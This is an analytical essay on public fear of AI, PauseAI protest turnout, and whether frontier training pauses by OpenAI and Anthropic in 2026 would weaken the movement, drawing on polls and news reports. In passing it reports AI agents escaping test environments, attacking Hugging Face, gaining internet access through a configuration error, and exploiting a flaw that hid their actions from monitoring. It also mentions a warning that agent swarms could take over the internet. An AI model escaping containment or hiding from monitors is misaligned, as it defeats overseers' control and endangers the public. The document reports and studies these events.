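In April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) found that 46 percent of Americans chose one of the top two levels of concern about AI ending the human race. When YouGov repeated the question in November, 43 percent did. So a large minority was already worried when protests attracted twenty people. In Britain, too, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, but no large protests followed that year.

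YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The lack of a rise among conservatives suggests that the summer's news did not frighten everyone who heard it. Conservatives may have trusted Trump's judgment of the danger, or disliked the people giving the warnings. But the two polls are about three years apart, so much of the rise among liberals could have happened well before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

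In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 39 percent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked the question in March. The poll's margin of error is 3 points. If the August poll had a similar sample, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so opinion may not have changed at all. August is also a poor baseline because the Hugging Face attack was already public. The question also covers every harm from AI, not only catastrophic risk.

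Other polls from September found a great deal of fear but have no earlier figures for comparison. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that Public First conducted for Politico between September 13 and 15. In that survey, 17 percent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Adding these three answers gives 61 percent of Trump voters and 72 percent of those on the left, a smaller partisan gap than in YouGov's figures. Forty-eight percent of Americans wanted to pause AI development.

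Taken at face value, the survey means that 17 percent of American adults, or more than 40 million people, expect AI to destroy humanity. The July march in San Francisco drew at most about 400. Many respondents probably answered without thinking hard about it or changing how they lived, but the gap is still much too wide for perceived danger alone to explain who takes part.

Some frightened people responded privately. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that almost one in four people in a British poll by Opinium said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Most of them had only cut back. Cutting back does almost nothing about the danger they had heard of, but it requires no organization and no belief that protest works, which may be why so many more people did that than joined a march.

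### Extinction, jobs and data centers

Many people in these crowds had come for reasons other than extinction. At the February march, Transformer's reporter met illustrators angry that AI companies had copied their work, and others worried about data centers, water use or the effect of chatbots on thinking. One participant, in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, recalled only a few references to human extinction and a general mood of opposition to big technology companies. Marchers in San Francisco in July mentioned rents, job losses and the environment as well as existential risk.

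The November march may have been different. All three protesters whom Yeni Şafak quoted by name spoke of extinction or of humanity losing control. This fits a summer of warnings about those dangers, but three interviews are a tiny sample, and a march that PauseAI organized alone would attract such people in any year.

Polls also find that extinction is not most people's main worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but worried much more about people using AI to harm others. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported on a King's College London survey from May, before the summer incidents, in which seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects and 57 percent expected widespread unemployment. People may therefore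 have joined these campaigns because of a threat to their jobs that escaped agents had not caused.

Of these concerns, data centers are the easiest to organize around. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 of them, the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland told the *Guardian* that its list of supporters had grown from 400 to 4,000. Its members study cooling systems and the power grid and file freedom of information requests. Fournes thought that AI's buildings gave protesters something concrete to oppose. Like the gas terminals in McAdam and Boudet's study, a data center is a relatively easy target, whereas a dangerous model may be trained anywhere and out of sight.

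Activism against data centers escalated sharply in the spring of 2025, long before Coxon's warning. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls fear of extinction and opposition to data centers "two distinct channels," which seems right about what people want. But the two overlap at protests because organizers deliberately combine them. Lurken argued that the different sides had to come together to have any effect. A broad coalition can hold a larger march, but the size of that march is a worse measure of how many people fear extinction.

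### Recruits who stay

None of the reporting discussed here shows how many of PauseAI's September recruits were still active a month or two later. The number can't be worked out from the November march, because nobody recorded how many of the marchers had signed up in September or how many had been involved for years. Pull the Plug had about 300 members in early October, but that total doesn't show how many people had joined and left.

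The surge in sign-ups may have been brief. The *Guardian* described a fourfold jump while the news was breaking in August and September. If that means an average of about 200 a week, the weeks outside the peak would have averaged roughly 140. That is still well above the earlier 50, but it suggests that interest fell quickly once Coxon's warning was no longer new. These figures count only new sign-ups, so people who had already joined could have stayed.

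The surge could still add more lasting members than a quiet week, even if most of the people who joined during it soon left. Suppose, with invented rates, that 30 percent of the people who join in a quiet week are active three months later, but only 5 percent of those who join in a week of alarm. A quiet week with 50 sign-ups would leave 15 lasting members, and the week with 681 would leave about 34, more than twice as many.

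PauseAI could test Miller and Krosnick's suggestion that threat is better at recruiting people than at keeping them. It would need to count how many of the September recruits attended a second event, do the same for people who joined in quieter months, and track both groups' beliefs about the danger. If the September recruits left sooner but were still just as worried, they would have left for some reason other than fading fear, perhaps because they had no local group or because nobody called them back.

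Following up with hundreds of volunteers takes staff, and PauseAI may have had trouble paying them. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how the group would tell its volunteers that it had money only until October. The commenter noted that local chapters mostly run themselves, but said that people who put serious time into organizing would want to know whether the central staff they relied on would still be there.

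Some earlier recruits did go on to more demanding work. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a PauseAI weekend that included discussions of European AI rules, after which several participants arranged meetings with their own members of the European Parliament. They had already given up a weekend for the cause, so they were probably more committed than most of those who filled in a form in September.

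## Would a pause in frontier AI lower the perceived danger while capabilities advance?

PauseAI and Stop the AI Race want a pause, meaning a temporary halt or limit on training or releasing more capable AI models. If they got one, they could face what SANE faced after 1963, when the test ban campaign collapsed even though nuclear testing continued underground. AI capabilities might keep improving, including in systems that nobody outside the companies that built them has used, while the news became less frightening.

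The argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. The public judges the danger of AI by events it can see.
2. A pause makes those events rarer.
3. Capabilities advance anyway.
4. Participation falls when perceived danger falls.
5. Without pressure from a movement, the pause lapses or its gaps stay open.

Two companies tested parts of this argument on a small scale in 2026. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, and Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data.

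### What the public can see

Events seem to sway even people who can read a company's internal test results. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down, the same attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI development. Outsiders can't observe that speedup, so they probably rely on incidents even more than Altman and Amodei did.

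But people also respond to warnings. Jacob Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI far more sign-ups than the attack did, and many Americans feared extinction in 2023, before any such attack. This broadens the first premise more than it refutes it, because a pause also changes what insiders have to talk about. A company that has paused will want to describe its precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November 30 essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei (2026) warned of AI that improves itself out of control, but he also told readers that with the right choices the risks could become "very small."

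Whether a pause makes incidents rarer depends on what it stops. The Hugging Face attackers escaped from a test. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI began the September pause after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning (in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success) and internal use of its most capable models. Agents had been escaping in these settings, so the pause should have prevented further escapes while it lasted.

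Anthropic's delay is different because it postpones pretraining, when a model only learns to predict data and can't break into anything. The delay prevents no incidents until the finished model would have come into use, which is months away.

A pause can also produce bad news. OpenAI spent part of its September pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported on October 23 that some had found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by a lot of web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's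 systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

Someone who read the papers that week could easily have become more worried, even though OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws. The second premise therefore holds better for harmful events than for reports of danger, at least early in a pause, when engineers are looking hard for problems and the company is willing to publish them.

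### What keeps running

Companies, governments and researchers have tried or proposed several kinds of pause, and each leaves different work untouched.

| Kind of pause | Example | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a new pretraining run | Anthropic, from November 2026 | Smaller experiments, further training of existing models, product releases |
| Stopping reinforcement learning and internal use of top models | OpenAI, September 2026 | Work on weaker models; other companies |
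| Holding back a release | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended for several weeks in 2026 | Training and research inside the company |
| Making new models wait before they help with AI research | Anthropic's 14-day rule | Training, release, and research by people and older models |
| Capping the compute used for training | An option in Amodei's essay | More efficient algorithms, chip production, longer reasoning |

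A hold on release may be the most misleading of these, because customers notice it at once while the company can keep training a stronger model. Fortune (2026) attributes the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US export controls and reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

Algorithmic research, the search for ways to get the same performance from less computing power, would continue under most of these pauses. Existing models can do some of it. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company that delays its next model but keeps using its best current one for research therefore slows its progress less than it might seem to.

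UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that Anthropic hadn't halted its smaller-scale research. He expected this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

People can also make existing models more capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws on advanced AI mostly assumed that capabilities come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to methods such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. A law that capped only the size of pretraining runs would not prevent those gains.

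Some developers haven't paused. Google, for example, released new models that autumn. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, a two-year pause in the United States alone would outlast the American lead. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than this in pushing the frontier forward, as opposed to catching up with it. If so, Chinese developers might slow down once they had nobody to follow.

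#### Two years of fixed compute

Suppose a law holds the largest training run at its current computing power for two years while algorithms keep improving. "Effective compute" is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute is 9 times as large after two years, even though no company has used more computing power in a training run. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, effective compute is 36 times as large.

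The last column of the table shows what would have happened without the law, assuming companies would have quadrupled their use of physical compute each year (16 times as much after two years).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after two years, with the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 144 times |
| 6 times | 36 times | 576 times |

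These rates are assumptions, and the true ones could lie outside the table. Past efficiency gains are hard to measure because companies changed their algorithms, data and model sizes at the same time. The cap might also reduce the gains, since researchers sometimes need a large experiment to learn whether an idea that worked on a small model works on a big one. If the cap cut the yearly gain from threefold to twofold, effective compute would grow fourfold over two years instead of ninefold.

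The cap slows progress a good deal even in the faster cases. If each doubling of effective compute improves capabilities by about the same amount, which is only a rough rule, ninefold growth with the pause is 3.2 doublings and 144-fold growth without it is 7.2. The pause would have prevented a little over half of the improvement, though AI would still have improved.

Chip production during a pause matters mainly for what happens after the pause ends. If factories kept making chips and companies kept installing them, the first large training run after the cap expired could use 16 times as much compute as the last one before the cap. Much of the progress the pause had prevented might then arrive within a few months, so the public would see a very steep rise in capabilities after two fairly calm years.

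However, growing capabilities don't necessarily mean growing danger. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about safety. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and it says it found and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. If work like this lowers the chance of disaster faster than new capabilities raise it, people are right to feel safer during a pause. The third premise is well supported as a claim about capabilities but much less certain as a claim about actual danger, and nobody has a good way to measure how far the two differ.

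### Would people leave?

As in the earlier numerical example, a fall in perceived danger weakens the case for acting unless efficacy rises in proportion. The disappearance of so many peace groups at the end of the Cold War is probably the best evidence that participation can then fall too. Groups that campaigned for a pause may also lose supporters who think the campaign has won, even if those supporters are no less afraid of AI.

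Perceived danger has been a poor predictor of participation, since far more people fear AI than march against it. Regular marchers may have followed the subject for years, and those who understand pretraining won't mistake a delay in it for the end of the race to build more capable AI. Others joined because of concerns about their jobs, their artwork or a local data center, which a pause in training would not address.

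The premise is more convincing for recruits than for these regulars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign has 1,000 active members, loses 10 percent of them every month and recruits 100 new ones, so its size is stable. If a pause makes the subject less urgent and halves recruitment to 50, the campaign has about 770 members after six months and 640 after a year, and it settles at 500. Members still leave at the same rate, so organizers who looked for a wave of resignations would find none, and might blame the decline on their own recruiting.

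### Would a pause last without pressure?

Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a slower race but each gains by continuing while the others stop. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Fortune mentions a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that governments afraid of falling behind could tolerate catastrophic risks. These concerns give companies and governments reasons to end a pause early.

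Voluntary pauses are also easy to end. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments and didn't commit to them permanently. Companies can also fall short of firmer promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi writes that neither has fully done so, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

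Protesters, however, don't seem to have caused these pauses. OpenAI stopped because a model had reached the internet, and Anthropic says it wanted better security and alignment (making a model's behavior match what people intend). If incidents, employees and the companies' own fears produced the pauses, the same forces could maintain them after the protests ended.

A legal limit might last without public pressure. The governments that signed the 1963 test ban treaty kept to its ban on atmospheric tests long after the campaign against testing had collapsed, because staying in a treaty requires no new decision. Closing the gap that allowed underground tests did require a new decision, and by then few people were asking for it. So the argument that limits need sustained public pressure is strong for closing gaps and extending pauses that expire by default, but weak for keeping a permanent legal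 limit.

### The company pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had stopped some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) said that the industry seemed to be "sort of paused," though no formal agreement existed. So a few companies' separate decisions had given an experienced technology writer the impression of a general slowdown.

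OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after the September pause, but did not announce this until October 23. Anyone who relied on its announcements could have believed for three weeks that training was still paused. The five premises predict this kind of gap between perceived and actual danger, although this one was brief and there is no evidence that it calmed anyone.

Anthropic's delay is even harder to observe. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. In an October 26 investor filing, it listed the delay among the risks of buying its shares. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the same decision as a safety measure. In between, on November 9, Anthropic released the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

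One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone would be tempted to blow the whistle. Tech Trenches is scathing about the announcement but accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. That seems right, but outsiders still can't tell how much capability work the delay prevented.

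Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had "delayed" one pretraining run, and in the same essay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." As the news spread, StanislavKrym and UA.News both called the delay a pause in their headlines. Readers who saw only those headlines could have thought Anthropic had paused AI development, which Amodei had just rejected.

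These episodes are too small to show whether a long pause would demobilize anyone. The movements that declined in earlier cases did so over months or years, while OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. Each pause covered one company, so the public had little reason to think the race had stopped. Other news also makes the effect of OpenAI's pause hard to isolate, because Trump dismissed extinction risk days before it began and the White House accord was signed during it. The London march took place in the month Anthropic's delay began, but Amodei didn't publish his essay until the 30th, so the essay can hardly have reduced turnout.

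Campaign figures would not have helped much, because PauseAI's weekly sign-ups had varied more than tenfold within a few months, so a 20 percent drop caused by a two-week pause would be undetectable. A useful test would need a pause that lasted at least a year and covered most of the leading companies. Researchers would have to interview the same people throughout, while independent evaluators measured the models inside the companies.

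### Why a pause might bring people out

A government or company that pauses AI development admits that campaigners had a point. The danger is hard to dismiss as science fiction once the developers have stopped work because of it. On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Someone who had ignored protesters might pay attention to that call from OpenAI's leaders.

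The first political reactions fit this view. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Safety experts objected that Amodei's proposals wouldn't prevent the most dangerous advances. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) also describes growing calls in Washington for new restrictions. Nobody in these reports treated the delay as a reason to relax. But Casar, Sanders and the experts were already committed to the issue, so their reactions tell us little about how an occasional marcher would respond to a reassuring headline.

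The stated reason for a pause probably affects what people learn from it. OpenAI paused after an escape, which confirmed a specific danger. Amodei stressed that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's delay. His explanation may well be true, and it makes Anthropic look more responsible, but it gives the public less reason to worry.

A pause could also raise campaigners' sense of efficacy by showing that the race can be slowed, after years of hearing that it can't. But it would encourage participation only if people believed that participation had helped. SANE's members had good grounds for believing this in 1963. OpenAI and Anthropic gave protesters no credit, so a volunteer might reasonably conclude that Amodei's judgment matters and her own doesn't. A pause that a legislature passed after a visible campaign would be much better evidence that protest works.

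The strongest argument that a pause would not lower the perceived danger may be that many of AI's effects would remain visible. If developers stopped training new models, employers could still use existing ones to replace workers, and criminals could still use them to write malicious code. Companies would also keep building data centers to serve current customers. Since most people worry more about jobs and misuse than extinction, a pause might leave their main reasons for protesting intact.

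That would sustain protest about AI without necessarily sustaining pressure on frontier development. After 1963, SANE survived by turning to the Vietnam War. A coalition against AI could likewise remain large while most of its members moved on to job losses and water use, which they can see, and only a few specialists still focused on the next training run. The change wouldn't show up in the size of marches, but it would show up in the placards and, more reliably, in the coalition's list of demands.

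A pause that is about to end creates a new threat, because people who have got used to a limit may see its removal as a loss. But they have to know in advance when it will end. Anthropic's delay has no fixed end, since the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied in January, and OpenAI announced the end of its pause only after it had ended. Short, voluntary and open-ended pauses may therefore be the worst kind for a movement, because they reassure people without giving them a date to organize around.

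### Keeping up the pressure

Campaigners can't control how the public reacts to a pause, but they can ask for one that is harder to forget. Some measures would affect how much danger people perceive by helping them see what is happening inside the companies. Others would create a threat with a known date or an opportunity to win something more.

#### Measuring what the public can't see

OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, which it considers the closest thing to an IQ for models. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using a common measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with private tests that companies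 can't prepare for and outside evaluators who test models before release. Outside testing matters most during a pause, because customers may never see the most capable models.

Most people won't follow an index, just as few followed the details of arms control, and a small change in perplexity won't frighten them. It would probably work better to publish a short report on what the best internal model can do now that it couldn't do when the pause began. Journalists could use it, and so could a volunteer explaining to a friend why the campaign isn't over.

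Incident reports would also help, and Amodei wants a law requiring companies to publish reports of serious incidents. If a pause makes incidents rare, the reports could contain little, and readers could take that as proof of safety. Near misses and the results of escape tests, like those OpenAI published in October, would provide some of the missing evidence. They need independent checking. METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the flaws they found. thezvi adds that companies could easily game written risk reports, and claims that Anthropic has already prepared one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it actually uses.

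Honest measurements might also show that the danger is falling. Some people would then stop campaigning, and they would be right to do so. A campaign that publishes only the alarming figures is putting keeping its members ahead of informing them.

#### Setting a date

A legislature could require a vote to renew the pause every year or two. Each vote would give the movement a date, a place and named politicians to persuade. A single bill seems easier to organize against than a danger with many sources, as Zepeda-Millán found with immigration.

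Any renewal vote could fail. If each has an 80 percent chance of passing, the chance of passing three in a row is about 51 percent. A permanent law stays in force unless its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. Renewal votes make sense if the movement uses them to strengthen the pause, or if the only alternative is no law. They would be a poor replacement for a permanent limit that already worked.

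Campaigners could get some of the benefit without legislation. Before January, they could ask Anthropic to name the date when it will decide about pretraining, publish the security standards it plans to meet, and let an outside evaluator report whether it met them. These requests are modest, since Anthropic says it wants more outside scrutiny.

#### Asking for the next thing

Unlike the test ban movement, an AI campaign could prepare its next demand before it won a pause. Ideally, that demand would be small enough to win.

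Anthropic's waiting period would be a good focus for campaigners. The company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the law should start with 60 to 90 days, and AI Futures Project's best guess is about nine months. Campaigners could first ask Anthropic to adopt the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the law, then ask other companies to match it, and then argue for a longer wait. They could also ask who checks compliance, since Anthropic currently decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the rule, and what counts as capabilities research, which is not.

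In his fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But he proposed no numbers for the thresholds, so whoever sets them will largely determine what the rule does.

Politicians can respond to a small demand by granting a weak version and taking the credit, a danger the nuclear freeze campaign discovered. It probably helps to have allies asking for much more. For example, Casar and Sanders's proposed ban makes a 90-day wait look moderate, whatever its chances of passing.

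#### The price of exaggeration

When incidents become rare, advocates may be tempted to compensate with stronger warnings. Tech Trenches responded to Amodei's essay by saying that it had heard the same thing since 2019. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win regulations that suited it. Both were attacking a company that sells AI. Activists have less obvious reasons to exaggerate, but ordinary listeners may not distinguish their warnings from the company's.

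Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the next few months are unusually dangerous. A campaign she trusts issues urgent warnings in 90 percent of dangerous periods and 10 percent of ordinary ones. When it warns her, she should raise her estimate to 69 percent (0.18 divided by 0.26). If the campaign issues urgent warnings 90 percent of the time whether or not the period is dangerous, a warning is not evidence of danger, and her estimate should stay at 20 percent.

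A pause makes this worse, because a successful precaution can look like a false alarm. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. If companies slow down and no such thing happens by September 2027, some people will say his warning was a false alarm, even though the slowdown may be what prevented the takeover. The best protection is for warnings to state what is likely to happen if capabilities keep improving at their current rate without better safeguards. Campaigners would also have to say so when a pause has made things safer, even if fewer people come to the next march as a result.
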